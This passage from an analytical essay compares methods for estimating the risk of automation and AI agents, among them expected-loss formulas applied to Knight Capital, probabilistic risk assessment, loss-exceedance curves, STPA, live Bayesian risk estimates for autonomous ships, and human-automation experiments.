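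Average severity can rise with automation even if no kind of failure gets worse, because automation may eliminate many small mistakes and leave the few large ones. In the payment example, the large failure also gets worse. When the manager stops approving payments, the expected number of harmful events falls by a factor of about four, from 80.1 to 20.1 a year, but the average loss per event rises by a factor of about ten, from about $2,600 to $26,900. Both changes are in quantities that Srivastava and Sah hold constant or leave out of their explanation. Together they raise expected loss by a factor of about 2.6. A company with several kinds of failure should calculate the loss from each one separately and then add them up, so that it can see which one is responsible for any increase.

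### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The best account of what went wrong is in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight was updating a program that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, orders on that server activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. The program sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders.

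Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm had no automatic limit on its total exposure and no procedure for halting the program. While trading continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then made the same mistake.

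Srivastava and Sah try to work out how likely this failure was. They estimate that Knight could have lost at most $500 million, use 0.9 as the propagation probability, and write:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment of new software. But the calculation wrongly uses the $440 million Knight actually lost as its expected loss. The same reasoning would imply that a $300,000 house with $294,000 of fire damage had a 98% chance of catching fire. Knight Capital Group (2012) later reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, which would give an impossible probability of 102%.

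Estimating P(F) would require knowing how many of Knight's deployments went well. If one in 1,000 went as badly as this one, the expected loss would be about $461,000 per deployment, and paying a second technician to check the servers would still make sense. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. The case for cheap controls at Knight therefore doesn't depend on the figure of 0.98.

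Srivastava and Sah compare two remedies. More oversight, which they represent as lowering A from 0.9 to 0.3, cuts the expected loss to $74 million. Better testing, which lowers P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1, cuts it to $45 million. They nevertheless conclude that Knight should have shifted its spending towards oversight. That could be right if oversight was much cheaper than testing, but they don't estimate the cost of either remedy.

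The value of 0.3 also conflicts with their own method for scoring automation. They give a system three scores from 0 to 1, and A is the highest of them:

| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves | 1 if the system decides |
| Override | People can easily stop the system | People can't stop it |
| Detection | People notice failures quickly | People notice failures slowly |

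The oversight scenario includes human approval of unusual orders. Approval scores 0.5, so A can't be as low as 0.3. If the program still sends ordinary orders without approval, A should arguably stay at 1. The credit example has the same problem, since it combines human approval with an A of 0.1.

Srivastava and Sah set A to the highest of the three scores because a single weak point can let a failure through. But once a system decides alone, A is 1 no matter how quickly people can notice a fault or switch the system off. A better off-switch would then not reduce the expected loss, although they recommend off-switches for that purpose. They could avoid this by estimating how each score affects propagation instead of combining the scores first.

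An off-switch at Knight would mostly have reduced severity, by shortening a failure that had already begun to cause harm. If losses had built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes instead of 45 would have cut them from $461 million to about $51 million. The true figure could be quite different, because Knight's own orders moved share prices and the firm then had to sell what it had bought. More generally, the SEC says the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

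Srivastava and Sah partly accept this. They write that an AI agent's mistakes may build up over several actions before anyone notices, which raises severity as well as propagation. They also suggest that Knight's high degree of automation may have discouraged thorough testing, which would raise the failure rate. Their main case may therefore violate both assumptions that the general version drops.

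### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) follows each path from an initial event to the harm and estimates the probability of every step, whereas a single formula lumps together every way a system can fail. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). An event tree runs forwards from an initial event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works.

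This approach is harder to use for AI because it relies on engineers knowing the main ways a system can fail. Unlike a reactor, a language model has no parts with known failure rates, and people use it for tasks its developers never considered. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI that uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities, with a workbook that guides assessors through the process.

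Assessors first record the system, its access and safeguards, and the period they are assessing, such as one year. They then look for hazards by going through a list of the system's features in four categories: capabilities, specialist knowledge, "affordances" such as access to tools, and the parts of society that the system could affect. For each feature, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. For example, an AI agent that helps a criminal carry out a fraud has succeeded at its task, so Srivastava and Sah's formula would miss the harm unless somebody counted the success as a failure.

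Next, assessors describe the path from each hazard to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest working in both directions, from the system's features to possible harms and from known harms back to what would have to happen first. They also list ways a problem can spread or grow, such as small harms accumulating or many copies of a system making the same mistake at once.

Assessors then give each scenario one of six severity levels. The table shows the thresholds for deaths and financial damage, though the workbook also covers unemployment, environmental damage and other harms.

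| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more | The Second World War |
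| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more | A third world war |

The $40 billion may be a misprint for $400 billion, since one death is equivalent to $10 million at every other level up to the fifth. The payment agent's worst fault costs $5 million, too little to reach even the lowest level. Knight's loss would be at level 2.

Assessors calculate likelihood by estimating the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. They then assign the result to one of nine levels. Level 8 means a chance of 10% or more, level 7 means 1% to 10%, and each level down to level 1 is ten times less likely than the one above. Level 0 covers anything rarer than one in a trillion, so probabilities between one in a trillion and one in 100 million have no level.

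Suppose a trading firm assesses the risk of a program like Knight's over one year. It estimates a 20% chance that a serious fault gets into an update, a 50% chance that its checks miss the fault, and a 40% chance that losses then pass $200 million before anyone stops the program. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance, which is likelihood level 7. Together with severity level 2, that gives a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

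In the final step, the workbook combines the scenarios by showing the highest risk level of any scenario, both for each group of features and overall. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate counts. As with the DTA's rule of taking the highest rating, mild scenarios can't lower the overall result, but ten scenarios at level 5 get the same result as one. The difference appears only in a second output, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

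### Where automation enters

Wisakanto and colleagues have no single score for the degree of automation, but account for it in several parts of their assessment. They count autonomy among the capabilities, and speed and scale, access control and access to tools among the affordances. Human checks can appear as steps in a pathway, and assessors record safeguards at the start. To compare two degrees of automation, a company has to assess the system at each one, and can then see which pathways have changed.

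This method takes far more work than multiplying three numbers, but it lets automation affect any part of the calculation. In the trading example, a second technician could lower the chance that checks miss a fault from 50% to 10%, and an automatic limit on exposure could lower the chance of a $200 million loss from 40% to 10%. Together, these safeguards would reduce the probability of the whole scenario from 4% to 0.2%. The firm could also see how much each safeguard contributed, and could add a separate scenario for smaller losses that the limit doesn't prevent.

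The risk levels hide much of this improvement, since a 20-fold drop in probability lowers the risk level only from 5 to 4. The 5.7-fold rise in propagation from the credit example might not change the risk level at all, because it could raise the probability of a scenario from 1.5% to 8.5%, and both are in likelihood level 7. Although the method calculates probabilities, it ends with a risk matrix, so it has the same problem of range compression. To compare degrees of automation, a firm should use the probabilities from the earlier steps.

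Multiplying the average failure rate by the average miss rate can understate the risk when both rates are higher on the same cases. Suppose half of a company's invoices are easy and half are hard. The agent gets 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones wrong, and the manager misses 10% of the errors on easy invoices and 50% on hard ones. Overall, 2.3% of payments go wrong, but multiplying the average failure rate of 5% by the average miss rate of 30% gives only 1.5%. The estimate is too low because most of the agent's errors are on hard invoices, where the manager is also more likely to miss them. A test that planted equal numbers of errors in easy and hard invoices would therefore understate the share of the agent's actual errors that the manager misses.

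A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. Arrows could run from the difficulty of an invoice to both the agent's errors and the manager's, and from the degree of automation to failure, propagation and severity. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks partly because they can model events that have never happened. The probabilities for such events still have to come largely from expert judgement, however, and Ziosi and colleagues say the limits of that judgement are underexplored for the most advanced AI.

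Jackson and colleagues call PRA for AI "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the workbook, it was an early version in its first user tests, and they had not yet published full case studies. They accept that teams may reach different estimates and say the aim is to expose the reasoning to challenge. That seems a fair aim for unprecedented dangers. A company choosing between three ways to pay its suppliers can do better because it can count many of its own failures.

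### The chance of a very large loss

Wall's objection to risk matrices, that they ignore how much a company wants to avoid each loss, also applies to expected loss. A guaranteed loss of $500,000 every year, a 10% chance of losing $5 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million all have the same expected loss. A medium-sized company could budget for the first loss, might survive the second and would go bankrupt after the third.

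Knight's August 2012 deployment nearly bankrupted the firm, which survived because investors quickly put together $400 million (Gandel, 2012, *Trading plummets at Knight Capital*). Yet if one deployment in 1,000 went that badly, the expected loss would be $461,000 per deployment, which might look like an ordinary business expense.

Wisakanto and colleagues give severity extra weight in their risk levels. They place a one-in-50-million chance of a $400 trillion catastrophe at level 6 and a 50% chance of losing $1 billion at level 5, although the expected loss is $8 million for the first and $500 million for the second. Many people would agree that a global catastrophe deserves priority, but the risk levels don't show how much expected loss an organisation accepts elsewhere by putting it first.

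The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the matter either. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that "combination" could mean several things. The paper argues that the Act implies looking at severity first. It also warns of "risk hacking", where companies that can choose their own method pick one that makes their systems look safe. The payment company could do this by measuring the likelihood of its repeating fault per payment instead of per year.

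A loss-exceedance curve shows, for every amount of money, the probability of losing more than that amount in a year, so there is no need to choose one way of combining likelihood and severity. The table gives some points on the curves for the payment agent, assuming that ordinary errors cost their average amount each year and that the repeating fault occurs at most once.

| Chance of losing more than this in a year | Agent drafts, clerk pays | Agent pays after approval | Agent pays alone |
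|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| $300,000 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| $500,000 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| $1 million | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| $4 million | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $210,000 | $540,000 |

The area under each curve equals the expected loss. For the agent that pays alone, the curve is at 100% up to $40,000 and at 10% for the next $5 million, which gives $40,000 + $500,000 = $540,000. The curve therefore gives the expected loss and shows where the losses come from.

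With more kinds of failure, a company would need a computer to draw the curve. Cybersecurity analysts already do something similar using Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. Analysts estimate a range for how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and how much they cost. A program then simulates thousands of possible years by drawing a value from each range. The share of simulated years with losses above $1 million is the estimated chance of losing more than that in a year. The curve is usually least reliable for the largest losses, where a company has the least data.

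The company can also limit its chance of a very large loss while minimising its expected loss. Suppose a loss of more than $1 million would bankrupt it, and it won't accept more than a 1% chance of that each year. If the agent pays alone, the chance is ten times that limit. The other two arrangements meet the limit, and approval has the lower expected loss of the two.

The company could also change the agent's permissions by having the bank automatically block its payments once a repeating fault had cost $800,000. The agent could then pay alone with an expected loss of $40,000 + $80,000 = $120,000 a year and almost no chance of losing more than $1 million. That would make full automation the safest arrangement on both measures, provided the block works and doesn't delay too many genuine payments.

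## Analysing failures of control and updating risk in operation

In the payment example, full automation is the safest arrangement because of the bank block, which works only against a fault the company already knows about. An expected loss likewise covers only the failures somebody has listed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the traditional ways of making such a list miss many accidents in automated systems because they look for parts that fail. Software seldom fails in that sense. In these accidents it does what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the setting where it is used.

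One of her examples is the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. The composition of the pellets had changed since the original tests, which nobody had repeated. The ethylbenzene did react, and gas built up. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

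The automatic system and the relief valves had worked as designed, so multiplying their failure rates would have produced a small number unrelated to this explosion. Leveson accepts that broken parts still cause many accidents, but she defines risk by how well a system's controls can keep it within safe limits, such as a maximum pressure. Her method for finding weak controls is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

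### STPA on the agent that pays alone

STPA has four steps, which Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The payment company could apply them to its third setting, in which the agent pays without approval.

The company first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as money it can't recover. It then names the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is a payment from the account to somebody the company doesn't owe.

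The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and the information they get back. The agent sends payments through the bank, and the bank returns confirmations. The finance manager can stop the agent and gets a daily report. The agent also has a process model (Leveson's term), which here means its records of which invoices are unpaid and which account belongs to each supplier. If those records are wrong, the agent can reason correctly and still send money to the wrong account.

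In the third step, the company asks how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard ways.

| How the action is unsafe | Agent sends a payment | Manager stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A valid invoice goes unpaid | Wrong payments continue |
| Somebody takes it when it is unsafe | Money goes to the wrong account | Urgent payments don't go out |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The money has already gone |
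| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent keeps paying a settled invoice | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the cause |

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose a supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, which should now receive the payments. The finance company sends a reminder with its own account number. To prevent fraud, the agent ignores account numbers in messages and uses a file of approved accounts, which staff update once a month, so it pays the supplier instead. The finance company's software records no payment and sends another reminder with a new reference number, which the agent treats as a new invoice and pays as well.

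This is the repeating fault, and nothing has broken. The fraud check helps cause it, much as the automatic system at Moerdijk helped trap the gas. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's ideas to AI systems that people can no longer control. It also warns that a loss can occur while every component in a control loop works properly.

The company would also ask why the manager doesn't stop the agent. The daily report looks normal because it shows payments to an approved supplier, each with its own reference number. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* lists similar causes for doctors using diagnostic software, including misleading explanations and automation bias.

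The analysis produces design rules. For instance, the agent must not pay twice for the same order without a person's consent, and if an unfamiliar account number appears, payments to that supplier must pause until somebody has phoned the supplier. If the company had already analysed the arrangement in which the manager approved each payment, it could compare the two diagrams. The manager used to see every payment before it left and might have noticed the third one to the same supplier, but sees only the report when the agent pays alone.

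None of these steps requires understanding the agent's neural network. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that what happens inside the most advanced models is a separate research problem, but that hazards also arise from the system in which a company deploys them. Not having to analyse the network is an advantage over the military software index, which can require a code analysis that nobody can complete for a neural network.

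### What Leveson puts in place of likelihood

In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson keeps severity in the risk matrix but replaces likelihood, which she considers impossible to predict with any accuracy for a new design.

Leveson's evidence comes partly from the Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the developers had written the software rigorously. Leveson objects that a backup with the same design error will fail in the same way, and that careful programming doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. The assessment also rated failures one at a time. Losing the altitude reading may be harmless on a clear day, but not in fog when the crew has also lost the heading. Her team's STPA found realistic ways for the failures rated improbable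 to happen, many of which involved crew confusion without any broken parts.

She proposes that assessors rate hazards, such as flying too close to the ground, instead of individual failures. They would then base likelihood on the strength of the controls that designers could apply to each cause. Her example scale has four ranks, which the table applies to the repeated payments.

| Rank | Strongest available control | Example |
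|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design eliminates the cause | The payment system rejects any second payment for an order |
| 2 | Design makes the cause rarer or controls it | The agent compares order numbers before it pays |
| 3 | Somebody or something detects the problem and limits the harm | The bank blocks payments after $800,000 |
| 4 | Only training and procedures are available | Staff learn to look for repeated payments in the report |

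*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT, develops a full alternative to the military matrix from the same idea. It uses the effectiveness of safeguards in place of probability.

Designers can use the scale before they have any failure data, and it gives them a way to improve a bad rating. But likelihood depends on how often a control has to work as well as on how strong it is. Suppose one cause arises 100 times a year and a rank 2 control stops 99% of cases, so one gets through each year. Another cause arises once in ten years and training stops half the cases, so one gets through every 20 years. The scale rates the second cause two ranks worse, although it leads to one-twentieth as many accidents. Leveson admits assuming that stronger controls make hazards less likely, and argues that this is better than "making up probabilities for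 these factors out of thin air". She is probably right for a system with no history, but once the company has counted how often each cause arises, it should use the count.

She also says that setting levels of rigour for software has no scientific basis, since most software accidents start with flawed requirements. This is a little unfair to the military index, which makes requirements analysis mandatory at its three most critical levels. Her criticism applies better to the code analysis and extra testing, because a program can pass both by correctly implementing a flawed requirement.

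For two NASA projects, her team devised more elaborate scores. For one, which covered new air traffic control software, the team asked whether each tool would reduce controllers' awareness of the situation or the skills they need to act as a backup. These are good questions about any increase in automation. The team then turned the answers into weighted numbers and combined them, so the total has the same arithmetical weakness as OWASP's sum of factors.

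### What STPA adds to other methods

A recent medical example is MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. Heat sensors detect the patient's posture, software plans how the arms should move, and a radiographer approves the plan. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed the robot with two methods, SHARD and STPA. In SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each step of a process were missing, unprompted, early, late or based on a wrong value.

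The two analyses led the team to tighten all 19 of the robot's original requirements and add eight new ones. Of these 27 changes, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. The changes from STPA alone mostly concern what people believe about the robot. For example, the robot must show when its reading of the patient's posture is still provisional, because a radiographer who assumes it is final may approve a movement too early. It must also be clear at each stage whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to continue.

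SHARD had not produced these requirements, but the comparison wasn't fair because Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for actions by the radiographer and the patient, to avoid repeating the technical faults they had already found. They also worked from a model of the procedure, so they don't yet know whether the new requirements will prevent accidents.

Leveson's 2026 paper describes a fairer comparison at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, experts used HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard method, to examine its carbon dioxide removal system. In HAZOP, a team considers deviations such as "no flow" at each point. The experts recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply when another part of the plant tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half as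 many people and in less than half the time.

This result comes from one fertilizer plant, and Leveson invented the method she is defending. It is still more convincing than her story of a naval vessel that collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service, after the official assessment had ignored an STPA. She says the accident sounds like one of the scenarios in the analysis, but an STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, so one of them may well resemble any later accident. At the fertilizer plant, the other team had a list of 436 actions that omitted the important one.

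### Too many scenarios

Long lists are hard to use, and STPA doesn't identify which items matter most. Researchers in two recent studies of radiotherapy machines had to find their own solutions. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, studied a highly automated system that makes a new treatment plan from a scan at each session. They found 496 unsafe control actions, most due to interactions between staff and the system. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, studied a machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves, and found 595 causal scenarios.

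Foote and colleagues asked whether the hospital's existing checks would detect each unsafe action, and looked for remedies for the 239 that the checks might miss. Hindmarsh and colleagues asked clinical staff how interesting each scenario was, where "interesting" meant new, hard to prevent or not covered by existing checks. They pursued 61 scenarios. They explain that STPA assumes people should deal with every scenario, because any could lead to a loss, but that in practice there are too many.

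Of these two filters, detectability is easier to defend because it is close to the propagation probability. A filter for interest could drop an uninteresting scenario that happens every week. Neither filter fully ranks scenarios by risk, though other researchers are working on such a ranking. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), for example, uses electric aircraft that take off vertically as its test case. The simplest approach may be to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate probability and loss for the serious ones.

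STPA takes a lot of expert time. Seven members of Foote's team met for an hour every month for a year, and each worked several hours between meetings. Assuming four hours between meetings and full attendance, that is about 400 hours. The fertilizer study suggests that STPA can be quicker than HAZOP, but a company with many agents would still have to reserve it for those that are about to start acting without human approval.

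There is also no rule for when to stop the analysis. Foote and colleagues divided their system into 119 control actions and found about four unsafe versions of each. Hindmarsh and colleagues used only 21 control actions, partly because they treated the manufacturer's software as a black box, and found about five unsafe versions of each. The number of hazards depends heavily on how much detail the team includes in its diagram, so the first system's count, though nearly five times as high, does not mean that the system is nearly five times as dangerous. A team can stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new safeguards, but this is a judgement, and a tired team may stop too soon.

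### From an STPA to a live estimate

An STPA describes one control structure, but the control structure of some systems changes during use. An autonomous ship may steer itself across open water, and an operator on shore may then steer it into port. The weather, the traffic and the state of the ship's sensors also change. A risk rating made before departure can at best average over these conditions.

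Dynamic risk assessment updates the risk estimate while the system runs. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (2020), Utne, Rokseth and colleagues show how to build the model this requires from an STPA. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, that represents each part of the STPA. They distinguish four levels of autonomy: remote control, acting with an operator's consent, acting unless an operator intervenes, and acting almost independently.

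| Result of the STPA | Place in the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Final result | The ship doesn't keep a safe distance from obstacles |
| Unsafe control action | Influences the hazard | The guidance system chooses a route too close to an obstacle |
| Causal scenario | Influences the unsafe action | The ship detects an obstacle too late |
| Causal factor | Influences the scenario | Heavy traffic, high speed or an unreliable detection system |

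Engineers then give each item a few possible states, such as low, medium and high traffic, and estimate how likely each state is for every combination of the states that influence it. Sensors supply some of the states during the voyage, and the computer recalculates the rest.

Utne and colleagues want the model to give early warning that the ship may break a safety limit, and they suggest that such a system could help select the right level of autonomy. They don't supply the probabilities or design a rule for handing over control. The simplest rule would be to call the operator on shore when the estimated risk passes a set threshold.

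### One update with numbers

Suppose a ship's detection system is degraded in 2% of encounters with other vessels. The ship chooses an unsafe route in 5% of encounters when detection is degraded and in 0.1% when it is healthy. All these numbers are invented. Before any evidence arrives, the risk is:

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

The radar and the camera then disagree about the position of a nearby vessel. This happens in 60% of encounters when detection is degraded and in 5% when it is healthy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that detection is degraded becomes:

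(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

The new figure goes back into the first calculation. The table also shows the effect of a second disagreement, assuming the two are independent given the state of the detection system.

| Evidence | Chance that detection is degraded | Chance of an unsafe route |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 0.2% |
| One disagreement | 20% | 1.1% |
| Two disagreements | 75% | 3.8% |

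The risk has risen 19-fold in a few minutes, but an assessment made before departure would still show 0.2%. If the limit were 1%, the ship would call the operator after the first disagreement.

Whether the ship should hand over control depends on the operator as well as the ship. Suppose an operator who takes over at short notice chooses an unsafe route 2% of the time. Handing over after the first disagreement would nearly double the risk, from 1.1% to 2%, while handing over after the second would almost halve the risk at that point. A sensible limit is therefore the point at which the operator becomes safer than the ship's automated control, and the company has to study both to find it.

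### Later work on ships and cars

Later researchers have mostly had the ship respond by itself. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) connects an STPA-based network to a controller that weighs risk against operating costs. In the case study, the controller can change which machinery is running, which control mode the ship uses and how fast it sails. For example, such a ship could slow down after one disagreement between its sensors. *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* (2023) adds a method for verifying such controllers.

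*A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* applies a similar method to an underwater vehicle that follows the underside of sea ice. The vehicle chooses the behaviour that best serves its mission while keeping the predicted risk below a limit. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) says that ships still need human supervisors, for example in remote centres. Designers can also use these networks to choose between safety measures before a ship is built, as Chaal, Bahootoroody and colleagues (2022) do in *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships*.

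*UniSTPA* (2025) describes a study that combined STPA with a Bayesian network to estimate how reliably drivers take over from Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take control. STPA identified the conditions that cause drivers to make mistakes, and the network turned those conditions into probabilities. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links STPA to the car industry's own hazard analysis, so that each unsafe control action has a measure of risk.

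*UniSTPA* also points out that most earlier analyses of self-driving cars dealt with separate modules. Many newer designs use one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering or a planned path. If such a car has no separate "obstacle classification" step, an engineer can't put a sensor on it. The live estimate then has to rely on things outside the network, such as weather, speed and how hard the car brakes.

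### When the live estimate is wrong

A network can only warn of hazards that its builders included. At Moerdijk, the designers and operators believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, so a network built on their knowledge would have omitted that reaction. The operators saw the pressure fluctuate and thought it was normal for a restart, and the network would probably have classified the fluctuations as normal too. STPA reduces this problem by making the search for causes more thorough, but it can't guarantee that it will find them all.

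The example from Utne and colleagues is also far from complete. It covers one of the four unsafe control actions they identified for updating the ship's route, and they leave combining several networks for later work. Even that one action has five direct influences with two or three states each, which makes 162 combinations. Somebody has to estimate a probability for each combination, mostly without data, and updating poor estimates every second will not make them accurate.

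Sensor faults can push the risk estimate up or down. Suppose fog hides a vessel from the camera while heavy rain hides it from the radar. Both sensors then show nothing there. Because their readings match, the network in the example would lower its risk estimate from 0.20% to 0.14%, even though the ship can no longer detect the vessel. Adding visibility and rain as inputs would help, provided those measurements don't fail as well.

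A dirty camera lens causes the opposite error. It makes the camera disagree with the radar repeatedly for the same reason, so the second disagreement is hardly new evidence. If the network treats it as independent, the estimated chance of degraded detection rises to 75% when it should stay near 20%. Operators who get many such false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

Even a correct warning can come too late. Two ships sailing towards each other, each at 10 knots, get a nautical mile closer every three minutes, and an operator on shore who has been watching several vessels may need some of that time to work out what is happening. A car at 120 km/h covers a third of a kilometre in ten seconds. Utne and colleagues suggest simulating the next part of the voyage to estimate the future risk, so that the warning comes earlier. This works only for traffic that the ship has already detected.

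A system is therefore safer if it can do something harmless while it waits for a person. In the ship study, the emergency options include holding position and circling the nearest waypoint. A car in the fast lane has no equally good option, because stopping there can cause a crash. Pausing is easiest for the payment agent, which can stop paying and let its suppliers wait. If a day's delay costs $1,000 and the repeating fault would otherwise cost $5 million, the agent should pause whenever the chance that the fault has started is above 0.02%. Even if the estimate of that chance were wrong by a factor of ten, the company would lose little by pausing.

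## Do failures become rarer and worse as automation rises?

In the payment agent example, which uses invented numbers, mistakes become rarer but larger as the company automates more. If real systems behave the same way, frequency and severity are negatively correlated, and Cox showed that a risk matrix can then rate smaller risks above larger ones. If automation makes failures rarer but no worse, a score from before the change merely overstates the risk.

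Few researchers have compared actual losses at different degrees of automation. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people supervise a machine that then fails.

### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. It predicts a trade-off between normal performance and performance after a failure, and also that automation reduces people's workload while it is working properly. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the effect with a 2014 meta-analysis by members of the same group that pooled results from earlier studies.

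It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions within each experiment, starting at 0 for doing the task by hand. A version ranked higher if the machine did more of one stage of the task or took on later stages, so an aid that recommended an action ranked above one that only diagnosed the problem. They also ranked the results, counting two versions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which is +1 if a result always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

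| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rate it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

The benefit in normal operation is by far the best supported of these results. The loss of situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the drop in workload fell just short of significance. Rank correlations also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so −0.34 could mean that people recover slightly worse or much worse.

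The losses were largest in experiments that compared an aid that only analysed information with one that also helped to choose or carry out actions. Across the six experiments of this kind, the average correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters.

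The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of them, in which 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some students had no aid. Others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also listed what to do, or one that also carried out the plan once the student had confirmed it. Only the students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual work.

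In that experiment, problems began when the machine started acting, not when it started recommending. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with 30 people, similarly found that recovery suffered when people no longer carried out the task themselves. The boundary may therefore lie one stage later than the meta-analysis put it. That would be bad news for the company whose agent pays after approval, because the most automated aid in Berlin worked the same way. The students had to approve its plans and still struggled when the aid was gone.

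The usual explanation is that people who don't choose or carry out actions stop following the system closely, so they need time to work out what is happening when it fails. They also get less practice. Short experiments with students can detect the loss of attention, but they provide little evidence about skills that fade over years.

People may also fail to notice that anything is wrong. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed an automated aid's incorrect diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. Their own second experiment suggests that checking isn't always enough. Some participants saw information that contradicted the aid and discounted it, while others looked at the information without taking it in.

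### The dispute over professionals

Students who have just learned a task may not behave like people who have done it for 20 years. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

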